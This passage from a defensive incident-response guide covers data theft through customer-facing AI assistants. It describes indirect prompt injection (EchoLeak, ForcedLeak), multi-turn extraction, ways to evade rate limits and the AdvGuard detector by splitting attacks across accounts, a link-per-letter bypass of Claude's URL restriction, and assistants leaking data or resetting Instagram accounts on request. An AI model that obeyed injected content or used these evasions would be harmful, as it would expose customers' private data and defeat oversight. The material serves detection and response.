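| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | Reported July 28, 2025, public September 25 | One web form entry extracted email addresses from the CRM | No confirmed theft |
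| Superhuman AI | Reported December 5, 2025, public January 12, 2026 | One reply leaked parts of more than 40 emails | A demonstration, with no reported victims |
| De Ceukelaire's tests | Published September 2, 2026 | Agents disclosed other people's account data and login codes | Bug-bounty findings, with no reported theft |

Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product was real, but they report no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier finding of this type in Copilot, from February 2024, in which an email made Copilot hide inbox data in a link, although the victim still had to click it.

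A vendor's assurance that nobody exploited a flaw is limited evidence when an attack leaves as few traces as EchoLeak did. Still, a known flaw in an assistant does not prove that a breach occurred. The team has to find evidence of one in its own logs, as in the account-recovery breach at Meta, which a later section covers.

Indirect injection is also overrepresented in these cases, partly because researchers look for dramatic flaws in widely used products. A company whose lookup tool fails to check who owns an order has a simpler and probably more urgent problem. Two of Willison's three conditions, untrusted content and a way to send data out, are unavoidable in a customer chat because the attacker writes the messages and receives the replies. The company can restrict only the third, access to private data.

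### Permitted answers that add up to a forbidden one

An assistant can give away a secret without ever stating it. In what Balashov and colleagues call multi-stage inference, the attacker asks a series of mild questions, each of which narrows the possibilities. They measure the attacker's progress with information theory. Let S be the secret and H(S) the attacker's initial uncertainty about it in bits, where one bit is the most that a yes-or-no answer can reveal. After T answers, O₁ to O_T, the attacker has gained

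I(S; O₁…O_T) = H(S) − H(S | O₁…O_T),

which is the initial uncertainty minus whatever remains. If each answer reveals at most ℓ bits, the total gain cannot exceed T × ℓ, so the attacker needs at least H(S)/ℓ answers to learn the whole secret. A random nine-digit code has 10⁹ possible values, or about 30 bits, and therefore takes at least 30 yes-or-no answers.

How quickly an attacker can extract a customer's security code depends on the kind of question the assistant will answer. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, or 13.3 bits. If the assistant will say whether the code is above 5,000, it reveals one bit, and 14 answers of this kind are enough to find the code. If it only confirms or rejects exact guesses, its first answer reveals about 0.0015 bits and the attacker needs about 5,000 guesses on average, which would be slow for a person but quick for a program. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire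 report a case in which testers took over an account through an automated phone line by trying the last four digits of a Social Security number.

In one simulation by Balashov and colleagues, an attacker reconstructed a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns. These results come from a hypothetical company system with safeguards typical of 2025, and one model they trained for their defence tests had only 1.3 billion parameters. Current models may detect such questioning sooner, or may give fuller answers, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's risk. The bound on the number of answers is arithmetic, so it does not depend on the model.

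Their scenario also assumes that the confidential report reaches the model even though the user has no right to it. If the software never retrieves the report, the answers cannot depend on it and the gain is zero. Permission checks do not solve the problem when each answer is allowed on its own. An assistant might tell anyone whether an email address has an account, show the last two digits of a phone number to help with a login, and give the delivery town for a parcel number. Someone who collects all three has the start of a profile that the company would never have released all at once. In the log, this appears as a series of approved lookups about one person.

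An attacker can also extract data in small pieces. Anthropic's Claude could open only web addresses that the user had supplied or that had appeared in earlier results, a restriction meant to stop it from sending data out inside an address. In July 2026 Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul got around this restriction using a website with a separate link for each letter. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links in order. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

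### Why attackers split the work across accounts

Balashov and colleagues also model an attacker who wants to avoid detection. Let D_t equal 1 if the defences flag the attacker at turn t. The attacker then chooses questions to maximise

I(S; O₁…O_T) − λ × Σ Pr(D_t = 1),

where λ expresses how much the attacker fears getting caught. When λ is large, it pays to ask more questions that each reveal less. Using several accounts reduces the second term in another way, because a detector that adds up suspicion within one session starts again from zero in the next.

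Limits on attempts can fail for the same reason. One agent in De Ceukelaire's tests stopped accepting security codes after a few wrong guesses. Writing the same email address in a slightly different form allowed three more attempts, because the software counted it as a new address even though it led to the same account. This trick fails if each new request produces a new code. Switching from chat to phone can also work, since the phone system may not count attempts made in the chat.

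An attacker with separate accounts can also take risks with some and protect others. The attacker can use one account to probe for tools and provoke refusals until the company blocks it, then use another with a clean history to make a single, well-formed lookup. The second session looks like ordinary customer service when read alone.

When several accounts target one customer, counting attempts per targeted customer across all sessions and channels reveals the pattern and makes the limit on guesses effective. This fails when each account looks up a different customer, as a thief collecting records in bulk would arrange. The team then has to connect the sessions through similar wording, timing or network addresses.

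## Detecting an attack spread over many messages

A company can look for a multi-turn attack in four places: the text of each message, the pattern of the whole session, the assistant's replies, and the records its tools fetch. Many published defences check one message at a time, but an attacker who spreads an attack over many messages leaves the least evidence in each one. If the main worry is theft of customer records, the log of fetched records is usually the best place to start, because however the attacker words the request, the assistant still has to fetch someone else's record.

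### Four places to look

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages | Open requests for hidden instructions, from the first message on | A goal spread over several harmless-looking messages |
| The whole session | Repeated rewording toward one goal | Short attacks, and attacks split across accounts |
| The model's output | Prompt text, tool names or another person's details in a reply | Paraphrases, translations, and data that leaves by another channel |
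| Data access by tools | Records that do not belong to the verified customer, or too many records | Prompt extraction, and lookups that each follow the rules |

A message classifier gives every incoming message a risk score. It works well against people who ask openly. Nayan and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, and it caught between 91% and 97% of the messages in two established attacks. It caught about 35% of the messages from LeakAgent, an attacking model trained by trial and error to extract private text. LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, caught about 71% of LeakAgent's messages. The tests used both products' released settings, so tuning might have improved these figures.

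Session analysis uses the relations between messages. Most of the session-analysis systems that Nayan and colleagues review target jailbreaks or general privacy risks. One of them, TRACE, uses a model trained to read the whole conversation and then allow the request, treat it with caution or decline it. Their own system, AdvGuard, focuses on prompt extraction.

Output checks come closest to proving a leak, because the leaked text is in the reply. The simplest kind compares each reply with the system prompt and removes any overlap. In Nayan and colleagues' tests, such a filter still let the entire prompt through in 9% to 33% of cases, depending on the attack and the model. PromptKeeper let it through in 3% or less. It tests how likely the model would be to produce the reply, and replaces a suspicious reply with one generated from a dummy prompt. Overlap filters and log searches should also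 look for tool names and code strings, to catch translated copies of the prompt.

To catch leaked customer data, an output check can compare names, email addresses and order numbers in the reply with the verified customer's account. It has to cover everything the assistant sends, including links and images. A check of the chat window alone would have missed data leaked through a flaw that Willison describes in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain external images, and opening an email could send data to an attacker's website.

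Data access is the signal that depends least on language. The tool log shows whose record was retrieved, whether the attacker wrote in English or French, politely or under a false role. In a detection playbook, Microsoft recommends matching AI activity against file access and external web addresses, and warns that attempts to reach sensitive information can go unnoticed without proper logging. Microsoft wrote it for companies whose staff use AI tools, but the advice also applies to customer chats if "file" is replaced with "customer record". Access monitoring cannot reveal prompt extraction, because the prompt is already in the model's input and no tool has to fetch it.

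### How AdvGuard works

AdvGuard (Nayan et al., October 2026) combines a message classifier with an analysis of the session. It runs at the gateway in front of the model, so it can block a message before the model receives it. It has no access to the system prompt or the replies, so an alert means that someone seems to be trying to extract the prompt but doesn't show whether they succeeded.

1. **Message classifier.** A small language model, fine-tuned on known extraction attempts, scores each message from 0 to 1. A score above 0.8 can trigger a block at once. Harmless messages typically scored between 0.05 and 0.40.

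2. **Similarity graph.** Another small model converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. AdvGuard compares two embeddings, e_i and e_j, by their cosine similarity:

   sim(i, j) = (e_i · e_j) / (‖e_i‖ × ‖e_j‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the messages have nothing in common. AdvGuard finds the earlier message most similar to the new one and links the two if their similarity exceeds a threshold, τ. To set τ, Nayan and colleagues measured how similar each of 10,000 harmless messages was to its second-closest neighbour and chose the value that 80% of these similarities fell below.

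3. **Component score.** Linked messages form a group called a component. Its score is the sum of the similarities along its links, s_C = Σ w_ij. Each message links to at most one earlier message, so a component of 30 messages has 29 links. If their average similarity is 0.75, the component scores 21.75. A customer who rephrases a question once creates a single link and scores no more than 1.

4. **Outlier test.** Scores vary with the amount and kind of traffic, so a fixed limit would be hard to set. AdvGuard instead applies Grubbs' test, which measures how far the highest score lies above the mean in standard deviations: G = (s_max − mean) / SD. The component goes on to the last stage if G is too large to be a likely result of chance, at a significance level of 1%.

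5. **Graph classifier.** Someone who is polishing a letter with the assistant's help also sends a long run of similar messages, so AdvGuard examines the shape of the component as well as its score. Four equal links have the same total whether they form a chain, with each message resembling the one before, or a star, with every message resembling one original. AdvGuard redraws the component with each link as a point, and connects two points if their links share a message. A graph convolutional network, which repeatedly combines each point's value with those of its neighbours, then labels the component as an attack or as harmless. If it is an attack, AdvGuard refuses all further messages in that session.

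AdvGuard relies on the message classifier until a component contains 30 messages. It then runs the outlier test and graph classifier, and repeats them after every ten new messages. Nayan and colleagues chose 30 because smaller components gave poor results. In one representative test, the system caught 45% of attack messages with a minimum of five messages, 62% with ten, 97% with 20 and 98% with 30.

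### What the tests showed

Nayan and colleagues mixed attack messages into three public collections of multi-turn conversations. AdvGuard caught all of the attack messages and wrongly flagged between 1.34% and 3.42% of the harmless ones. PromptGuard and LLM Guard caught 85% to 90% of the attack messages. When the researchers combined four families of attack in one stream, AdvGuard caught between 98% and 99.1%.

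An ablation, in which they ran the system with some of its stages removed, shows how much the session analysis contributes.

| Stages in use | Recall | False positive rate on three conversation collections |
|---|---|---|
| Message classifier only | 69% | 1.88%, 11.5% and 18.3% |
| With the outlier test | 100% | 3.46%, 0% and 6.7% |
| With the graph classifier | 100% | 0%, 0% and 3.18% |

The whole gain in recall comes from adding the session history. The graph classifier lowers the false-positive rate by about 3.5 percentage points on two of the three collections. Small differences in this table deserve little weight, because the full system produced no false positives on two of the collections here, while its false-positive rate in the main test never went below 1.34%.

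The message classifier did much better in a separate test on five collections of cruder attempts, where it caught at least 95% with at most 1.2% false positives. Its recall evidently depends on how openly the attacker asks, so a vendor's figure for a message classifier means little without a description of the attacks used in the test.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. AdvGuard took 33 milliseconds per message on average, and 99% took less than 99 milliseconds. It handled about 22 messages per second, compared with 35 to 39 for the simpler products. An assistant that receives 100,000 messages a day averages little more than one per second, though a company would need to allow for busy hours.

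### Attacks that AdvGuard would miss

AdvGuard's session analysis needs 30 related messages, so Agarwal and colleagues' two-turn attack and Zheng and colleagues' 11-turn attack would both have ended long before it could start. Only the message classifier, which caught 69% of attack messages in the ablation, would have been active.

Ordinary customers rarely send 30 related messages. Conversations in the three test collections averaged about 4, 9 and 12 turns. Nayan and colleagues shuffled harmless and attack messages into streams of thousands, so their results mostly apply to a detector with a long message history. In a typical support chat, both the recall and the false positive rate could be closer to those of the message classifier alone. Grubbs' test also needs several components to compare, and a session about one subject may contain only one component.

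A company could lower the minimum to 20 with little reduction in recall, but lowering it to 10 would lose more than a third of the attack messages. The company would do better to test the system on its own chats, with attack messages inserted at realistic lengths. It could also use its harmless chats to set a more suitable threshold. Nayan and colleagues set theirs using general text, including maths problems and film reviews, whereas customers of one shop ask many of the same questions in nearly the same words.

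AdvGuard resets its graph periodically, for instance every 24 hours, so an attacker who returns the next day starts with a clean history. Nayan and colleagues exclude campaigns that use several accounts. They also exclude attacks that arrive only through retrieved documents or tools, which would rule out EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. All the test messages were in English. An attacker who switches languages or changes the style of every message may keep the similarities below the threshold, and Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that varied, heavily disguised messages can reduce the system's sensitivity.

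AdvGuard was also tested against LeakAgent and PLeak, two automated attacks that adjust to the target's answers. Without a defence, they recovered the exact prompt in 73% to 95% of cases. With AdvGuard, they did so in 1% or less. In one weaker result, LeakAgent's best reconstructions against Qwen 2.5 still scored 0.52 out of 1 for overlap with the wording of the real prompt.

The four protected models were small and open, and one of them, GPT-2, dates from 2019. AdvGuard reads only the incoming messages, so a stronger model would not directly change what it detects. But a stronger model could change the attack if it revealed more per answer, because the attacker would finish sooner. LeakAgent and PLeak could respond to refusals, but neither was designed to evade detection by a similarity graph.

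That difference has mattered for other defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks specifically against twelve published defences, some of them detectors. Most had reported attack success rates near zero in their original tests, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. AdvGuard appeared a year later, so it was not among them, but a company should assume that a determined attacker who knows how it works can do considerably better than LeakAgent did. AdvGuard is still useful against the many attackers who run standard tools and move on when those fail.

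### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector with perfect recall can still produce alerts that are almost all false. The share of alerts that are real is

(R × A) / (R × A + F × H),

where R is recall, F is the false positive rate, A is the number of attack messages and H is the number of harmless ones.

Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 harmless messages a day and 20 attack messages, and AdvGuard catches all 20. At a false positive rate of 1.34%, it also flags 1,340 harmless messages, so 20 of 1,360 alerts are real, or 1.5%. At a rate of 3.42%, it flags 3,420 harmless messages, and 0.6% of alerts are real. If an analyst needs two minutes per alert, a day's alerts take 45 to 115 hours to read.

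Most published tests don't show these proportions, because researchers include many attacks so that they can measure recall. In their main test on single-turn traffic, Nayan and colleagues used one attack message for every nine harmless ones. At that ratio, with the same false positive rates, 76% to 89% of alerts would be real.

AdvGuard responds to an attack by refusing further messages, which means many of those 1,340 false alarms would leave a customer unable to get help. Several alerts will often come from the same session, and grouping them reduces the reading and the number of customers affected, but not nearly enough to solve the problem.

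Combining the text alert with a count of the records accessed helps much more. Suppose the company also flags any session in which the tools return records belonging to two or more customers. Suppose these sessions contain one in 1,000 harmless messages, perhaps because a parent asks about a child's order, and 15 of the 20 attack messages. If this signal is independent of AdvGuard's alerts, combining the two makes the number of alerts manageable.

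| Rule | False alarms per day | Attack messages flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGuard at 1.34% | 1,340 | 20 | 1.5% |
| AdvGuard at 3.42% | 3,420 | 20 | 0.6% |
| AdvGuard at 1.34% and two or more customers' records | About 1 | 15 | 92% |
| AdvGuard at 3.42% and two or more customers' records | About 3 | 15 | 81% |

The figures for record access are invented, and a company should replace them with counts from its own logs. Treating the two detectors as independent is also optimistic, because someone who manages orders for a whole office may trigger both. If harmless messages that AdvGuard flags are ten times as likely as others to come from a session with several customers' records, the share of alerts that are real falls to 53% and 30%. One analyst could still read all the alerts in a morning.

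In this example, the combined rule misses five attack messages from sessions that extracted the prompt but never reached a second customer's record. It would also miss a thief who writes ordinary messages and exploits a lookup tool that fails to check ownership. A company should therefore use the combined rule to decide what needs immediate attention, but let some signals raise an alarm on their own. The clearest such signal is a returned record that belongs to someone other than the verified customer, unless that customer has permission to act for the owner. The remaining text alerts can go to a daily review, grouped by session.

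### Canary tokens and fake customer records

A canary token is a unique planted string or fake record whose appearance elsewhere shows that data has leaked. It avoids most of the false-alarm problem because customers have no ordinary reason to touch it. In a customer assistant, it can take three forms:

- A meaningless code in the system prompt. If the code appears in a reply, the assistant has leaked at least part of the prompt.
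- A fake customer record. No real customer owns it, so any lookup through the assistant deserves investigation. If the record includes a working email address, mail sent to that address suggests that someone has taken the record and is using it.
- A fake credential, such as a cloud key attached to an empty account. An attempt to use it shows that someone has read the text that contained it.

Fake records are much better at revealing bulk theft than at revealing a search for one person. If a fraction p of all records are fake and a thief takes k records at random, the chance that at least one is fake is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 1,000 fakes among a million records, the chance is about 10% for a thief who takes 100 records, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. Thieves who work through order numbers in sequence are easier to catch, because the company can place fakes at regular intervals. If every fiftieth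 number is a fake, any 50 consecutive numbers include one.

The fake records have to look real. The company also has to keep them out of its marketing, accounts and staff training, or its own software will trigger them.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported the largest published use of canaries in AI prompts, by the industrial security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Because each secret was in only one prompt, any use of it identified the prompt that someone had read.

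The canaries exposed breaches at three inference providers, companies that run models for others. None had noticed, although the earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, the thieves took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, along with a couple of hundred keys. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. The thief must therefore have been copying traffic where it first arrived.

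These thefts took place at inference providers and did not involve prompt injection. They matter to a company with a customer assistant because its chats may pass through such a provider, and its own session and tool logs would not show a theft there. *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (OpenRouter, 2026) describes how OpenRouter, which distributes requests among many providers, responded. It removed three providers and withdrew 125 endpoints (individual model services) from its list of endpoints that promise not to retain prompts, some purely as a precaution. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems and is adapting Dragos's method for its own tests.

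A triggered canary proves that someone or something read the planted text, but not that it was stolen. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the AI developer MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests and automatically opened some of them. In the requests it checked, MiniMax found no sign that outsiders had received prompts or replies. An opened link is therefore weaker evidence of theft than a login with a planted key, since an automatic link scanner would have no reason to try the key. Dragos advises developers to treat any use of a planted credential as an incident.

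The alert also has to be automatic. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes thieves who took 53 planted Amazon credentials from decoy servers over six days and tried to use them within ten seconds of each theft. If the keys had been real, a daily report would have come far too late.

### Linking accounts that belong to one campaign

If a company investigates only accounts that look up more than five orders belonging to other people, attackers can use ten accounts to look up four orders each and see 40 without triggering an investigation. The company has to link the accounts before it can add up their lookups.

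Nayan and colleagues argue that splitting an attack makes it less efficient, because the attacker needs more messages and has to combine the results. This is a fair point about long extractions, but the attacker spends little extra effort when an AI agent does the work unattended. Once an attacker knows how to trigger a lookup, the sessions need to share hardly any information.

Accounts may share a device, which the company can recognise from a cookie or from the browser's combination of settings. This works against careless attackers, but the thieves hrbrmstr describes used between 43 and 473 false browser identities per run, mixing the names of AI companies' web crawlers with old desktop and mobile browsers. Network addresses are also easy to change, and they can link unrelated accounts, since everyone in an office or on a mobile network may share a few addresses.

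Payment details are harder to replace, so two accounts with the same card usually belong to the same person or household. But an attacker who only wants to chat may never buy anything, and so leave no card to match. Stolen cards also make unrelated accounts look as if one customer owned them.

Timing can connect accounts that share no visible details. One account may become active a few minutes after the company blocks another, night after night. The lookups may be stronger evidence. If one account requests orders 1001 to 1020 and a new account begins at 1021, coincidence is unlikely.

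Reused phrasing helps link accounts when the shared words are rare. A company can use AdvGuard's cosine similarity measure to compare messages across sessions, but thousands of customers ask where their parcel is, and their messages will all match. The company should give more weight to long identical sentences, odd spelling mistakes and, above all, internal tool names that a customer could not know. An attacker with a language model can reword every message with little effort, so different phrasing is no evidence that two accounts are unrelated.

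The order of an attacker's actions is harder to disguise. hrbrmstr tied six cloud machines in several cities to one operator because each run followed the same routine, with the same probe, list of file names and attempt to use the stolen keys. For a chat assistant, the equivalent might be the same sequence across a dozen accounts: a question about tools, a failed lookup with a malformed order number, then a successful lookup.

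Canaries can also reveal connections between attacks. The Hacker News reports that one attacker appears to have breached two of the three providers, because someone used secrets from both on a single rented server. A company can do something similar by adding a different meaningless code to each session's system prompt. If the code from one account's session appears in a message from another account, whoever wrote that message has almost certainly seen text from the earlier session. This works only if the attacker copies the code, so it should look useful, such as a reference number for a tool.

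Linking sessions has its own base-rate problem, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of sessions. Ten thousand sessions a day make about 50 million pairs, so a test that wrongly links one pair in 10,000 would produce about 5,000 false links a day. If the company compares only the 100 most suspicious sessions each day, there are 4,950 pairs, and the same test produces a false link about every other day. But this leaves out sessions with no suspicious features, including the clean account that an attacker saves for the final lookup. To find those, the team can compare one confirmed attack session with all the others, which requires only 9,999 comparisons.

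A shared device or address is enough reason to examine two accounts together, but seldom enough to block the second one, because that account may belong to an innocent flatmate of the attacker.

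## How long discovery takes and how an alert becomes a confirmed breach

After an alert, someone still has to establish whether an attacker obtained customers' data. Six points in time show how long a company takes to find out:

1. First probe: the attacker's first attempt to learn what the assistant can do or will reveal.
2. First leak: the first reply that contains anything confidential, such as part of the system prompt.
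3. First customer record exposed: the first time someone without permission can see a customer's data.
4. First alert: the first sign of trouble to reach the company, whether from a detector, a customer's complaint or a journalist's call.
5. Start of triage: the moment when a person begins to examine the alert.
6. Confirmation: the moment when the team has good evidence that an unauthorised person obtained customer data or could open it.

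The company should record the last three points as they happen, because the legal notification period starts from awareness. It has to reconstruct the first three from logs. Each of those is only the earliest occurrence found so far, and the investigation may still find an earlier one. Some attacks do not include every point, and the one most often missing is the leak of the prompt.

### The intervals a company can shorten

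| Interval | How to measure it | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| First probe to first exposed record | From the earliest linked message to the first tool call that exposed someone else's data | Very little, because the attacker sets the pace |
| First exposed record to first alert | From that tool call to the earliest alert or complaint | Automatic checks on who owns each record, canary tokens, and a complaints channel that people read |
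| First alert to start of triage | From the alert's timestamp to the time an analyst opens it | Fewer false alarms, and an analyst on call at night and at weekends |
| Start of triage to confirmation | From opening the alert to the recorded decision | Logs that connect each reply with its session, tool calls and recipient |

The time from first exposed record to first alert usually matters most, because the company is losing data without knowing it. It is also the hardest to measure accurately. A company can only time the attacks it eventually finds, so a short average may mean that it misses the slow ones. If it deletes its tool logs after 30 days, it also can't trace any exposure back further than that, even if the attack began earlier.

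### The Instagram account-recovery breach

The best-documented breach through a customer-facing assistant happened at Meta, the owner of Instagram. In March 2026 Meta announced AI support that could reset passwords for all Facebook and Instagram accounts, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, people locked out of Instagram could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected any email address that did not belong to the account, but it sent the link anyway. The recipient could then choose a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

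Meta blamed "a bug in a separate code path" and told the regulator that the AI tool had worked as intended. The company has an interest in keeping blame away from its AI products, but the public evidence supports its account. In a video that Krebs on Security (2026) describes, the attacker connects from near the owner's usual location and simply asks the assistant to link a new email address. The breach happened through a chatbot, but it was not a clear case of prompt injection, and Willison thought it hardly counted as one.

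Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares such assistants to human support staff, who can also fall for a persuasive caller. Persuasion may explain why the assistant agreed, but a working check would have rejected the address however the attacker asked. A classifier looking for injection would probably have found nothing suspicious in the request, but comparing the address that received each link with the address on the account would have revealed every case.

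**How it came to light.** Instagram users posted on Reddit and X about hacked accounts on May 30 and 31, according to Business Today (2026). Instructions for the hack spread on the messaging service Telegram on May 31, and that weekend hackers posted pro-Iranian material from the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta disputes that the Obama account was hacked this way. Meta gives May 31 as the date of discovery but doesn't say what alerted it. The timing suggests that public attention did, or at least that six weeks of internal monitoring had not. Victims also told 404 Media that they could not get through to a human, so earlier complaints may never have reached anyone who could see a pattern.

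The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the start of the breach to April 17, 44 days before discovery. The attacks may have started earlier. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites 404 Media's finding that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. If anyone exploited the flaw in March, the exposure lasted at least 61 days.

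Meta told Maine that 20,225 people were affected. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports a total of roughly 34,000 accounts, based on internal documents that New York Times reporters saw. The two totals are compatible because hackers breached only 20,000 of those accounts. The other 14,000 probably include accounts whose passwords the attackers reset but could not use because of two-factor authentication, though Isaac and Tan do not say so.

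The right figure for the number of people whose data was exposed is 20,225, which is an upper bound. Meta counted users whose password was reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and whose accounts an unauthorised person had "likely accessed". SecurityWeek points out that some of those logins may have come from the real owners.

Meta told Nebraska that on the day of discovery it disabled the support tool and cancelled every reset link that the faulty code had produced. It then required a security check before anyone could log in to a potentially affected account. According to Isaac and Tan, the internal documents describe a narrower step, in which Meta decided to pause one experiment called "IG Forgot Password Chat" and leave all its products and every other entry point available. The two accounts can both be true if the experiment was the support tool Meta described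 to Nebraska, but neither source confirms that it was.

A Meta spokesman said on June 1 that the company had already fixed the issue. The June 5 letter still lists the email check as something Meta would repair before relaunching the tool, so "fixed" probably meant the tool was off. The Next Web reports that more users said they had lost their accounts on June 2. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* repeats claims from Telegram that Meta had only removed a button and left the underlying service reachable. It also cites Jane Manchun Wong, a well-known investigator of app code, who said she lost an account despite two-factor authentication.

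Nobody has confirmed these claims, and some of the reports have innocent explanations. An owner may notice on Tuesday that someone took over their account on Saturday, and Meta itself was forcing people to reset their passwords that week.

**When Meta told regulators and users.** Meta's letter to Nebraska is dated June 5, and this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reports that the Maine filing arrived late the same day. Users began receiving security emails and password reset requests earlier that week, but these did not fully describe the breach. The formal notice, Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), is dated June 12.

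The Maine listing gives June 19 as the date of consumer notification. Meta filed with Maine on June 5, so June 19 was most likely a planned date, perhaps the last day of a mailing sent in batches. June 12 is the better date for the formal notice, although no public record proves when each user received it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the reported start |
|---|---|---|
| April 17 | Start of the breach, according to Meta | 0 |
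| May 31 | Meta discovers the attack and disables the tool | 44 |
| June 1 | First press reports | 45 |
| June 5 | Meta informs Nebraska and Maine | 49 |
| June 12 | Date on the formal notice to users | 56 |
| June 19 | Notification date in the Maine listing | 63 |

By these dates, Meta took 44 days to discover the breach and five more to inform regulators. The delay is more likely to have happened because no software was comparing the two addresses, or because nobody acted on the alerts, than because a detector was slightly too insensitive. The 20,225 accounts average about 460 a day over the 44 days. If each takeover had only a 1% chance of triggering an alert, the chance of at least one alert in a day would be 1 − 0.99^460, or 99%. The attackers were probably much less active at first, but even at ten takeovers a day, the first alert would have come after ten days on average.

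### How few other cases have dates

Almost no other confirmed breach of a customer assistant has a public timeline. The dated cases involving Microsoft 365 Copilot, Agentforce and Superhuman were researchers' demonstrations, and the thefts that Dragos exposed took place at inference providers. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, mentions another incident at Meta, reported in March 2026, in which an in-house AI agent exposed sensitive user data to unauthorised people. He does not say when it began or was discovered, and does not describe an outside attack.

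The 44-day figure comes from one case, so it doesn't show how long discovery usually takes. It may be short for this kind of breach. More than 3,500 of the Instagram victims had their usernames changed, and people notice when they are locked out of their accounts. A customer would see no sign that a stranger had read their order history through a chat window.

### Five questions for triage

The analyst should first save the session, the tool and retrieval logs, and the current system prompt, so later changes can't destroy the evidence. The team can then work through five questions.

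1. Is the disclosed text real or invented? The team can check leaked instructions against the prompt that was live at the time, and customer details against the database as it stood when the assistant replied. Each detail needs its own check, because a model can attach an invented address to a real order number. The attacker's earlier messages matter too. If the attacker typed a phone number and the assistant merely repeated it, nothing new came out, unless the reply also confirmed that the number was correct.

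2. Did a tool return a record, or give someone access to one? In the Instagram case the chat itself need not have contained any private data, because the tool sent a link and the attacker could see the data only after logging in. The search should therefore cover actions such as password resets and changes of address as well as lookups. If no tool or retrieval ran, the model probably invented the record, though stored memory and training data are other possible sources.

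3. Did the data reach the attacker? A tool may return a record that the model never mentions, or an output filter may block the reply. The team needs the text that the software delivered, which can differ from the text the model generated. Some assistants display a reply as the model writes it, so the customer may see the first half before a filter stops the rest. Emails, links and images need checking as well. For a stolen account, the evidence comes in steps: the system sent a link, someone changed the password, someone logged in, someone read the messages. Meta could estimate how many accounts strangers had entered, but it told regulators that it did not know what personal information, if any, they had accessed. A successful login by a stranger is enough to confirm a breach, because proof of reading may never turn up.

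4. Is it still happening? The best evidence is a tool call made after the fix that shows the same fault. New complaints are weaker evidence because victims often notice late. The team should check the website, the app and any direct connection to the assistant's service separately, since removing a button closes only one of them. It should also look for access that outlives the fix, such as unused reset links or sessions where the attacker is still logged in. If the answer isn't clear within minutes, the team should assume that the attack continues.

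5. Are other sessions linked? The team can search for the same attacker, using shared devices, timing or lookups, and for the same fault. The second search is often easier and finds attackers who have nothing to do with each other. At Meta it would mean listing every reset link that went to an address not on the account. It should go back to the day the feature launched, because the first attack that anyone noticed is unlikely to be the first that happened.

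When an alert involves customer records, the second and fourth questions should come first, because investigators can often answer them quickly from the tool log and any continuing loss is the most urgent problem.

Triage can confirm a breach, rule one out or leave the matter unresolved. Cases with missing logs are unresolved, because a company that never recorded which records its tool returned can't conclude that the tool returned none. Someone senior should decide how to handle that uncertainty.

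### Severity levels and whom to call

Four levels are enough for most companies. The times below are suggested targets for starting triage, which companies can adjust to their size and risks.

| Level | What the team knows or suspects | Whom to call | Target for starting triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extraction attempts, with nothing confidential in any reply | The analyst on duty | The next daily review |
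| 2 | A leaked system prompt or internal document without personal data or credentials | The security lead and the team that runs the assistant | Four working hours |
| 3 | Possible exposure of a customer's record, a confirmed exposure of a few customers that has stopped, or a leaked credential | The incident lead, an engineer who can switch off tools, the privacy officer and a lawyer | 30 minutes, day or night |
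| 4 | Confirmed exposure that continues, affects many customers or lets strangers take over accounts | Everyone at level 3, a senior executive, the heads of communications and customer support, and any supplier that runs the model | Immediately |

The level should depend on what the attacker could reach, not only on how many victims the team has found. A reset link sent to a stranger opens one Instagram account, but the same request would have worked on any account without two-factor authentication, so the incident is level 4 even before anyone has counted the victims. A leaked prompt should be level 3 if it shows that only an instruction to the model keeps customers' records separate.

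Published response times need the same caution as the times in this table. A security supplier's promise to examine urgent alerts within 15 minutes is a target, so a buyer should ask for the median and the slowest tenth of the supplier's actual response times. A company can measure its own response times with an unannounced drill, preferably at a weekend, since Meta discovered the Instagram attack on a Sunday.

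Any analyst should be able to raise the level, while lowering it should require the incident lead and a written reason. The engineer called at level 3 needs permission to disable a tool without first reaching an executive.

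## Containing the attack and returning the assistant to service

The fastest way to contain an attack on a customer assistant is usually to cut off its access to customer records. This stops every attacker, including those the team has not found, and the assistant can still answer general questions. Blocking the known attacker stops only that attacker, and changing the system prompt may not stop any of them.

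### The first steps and their order

Several people can take these steps at once. For one engineer alone at night, this order protects the most data and evidence:

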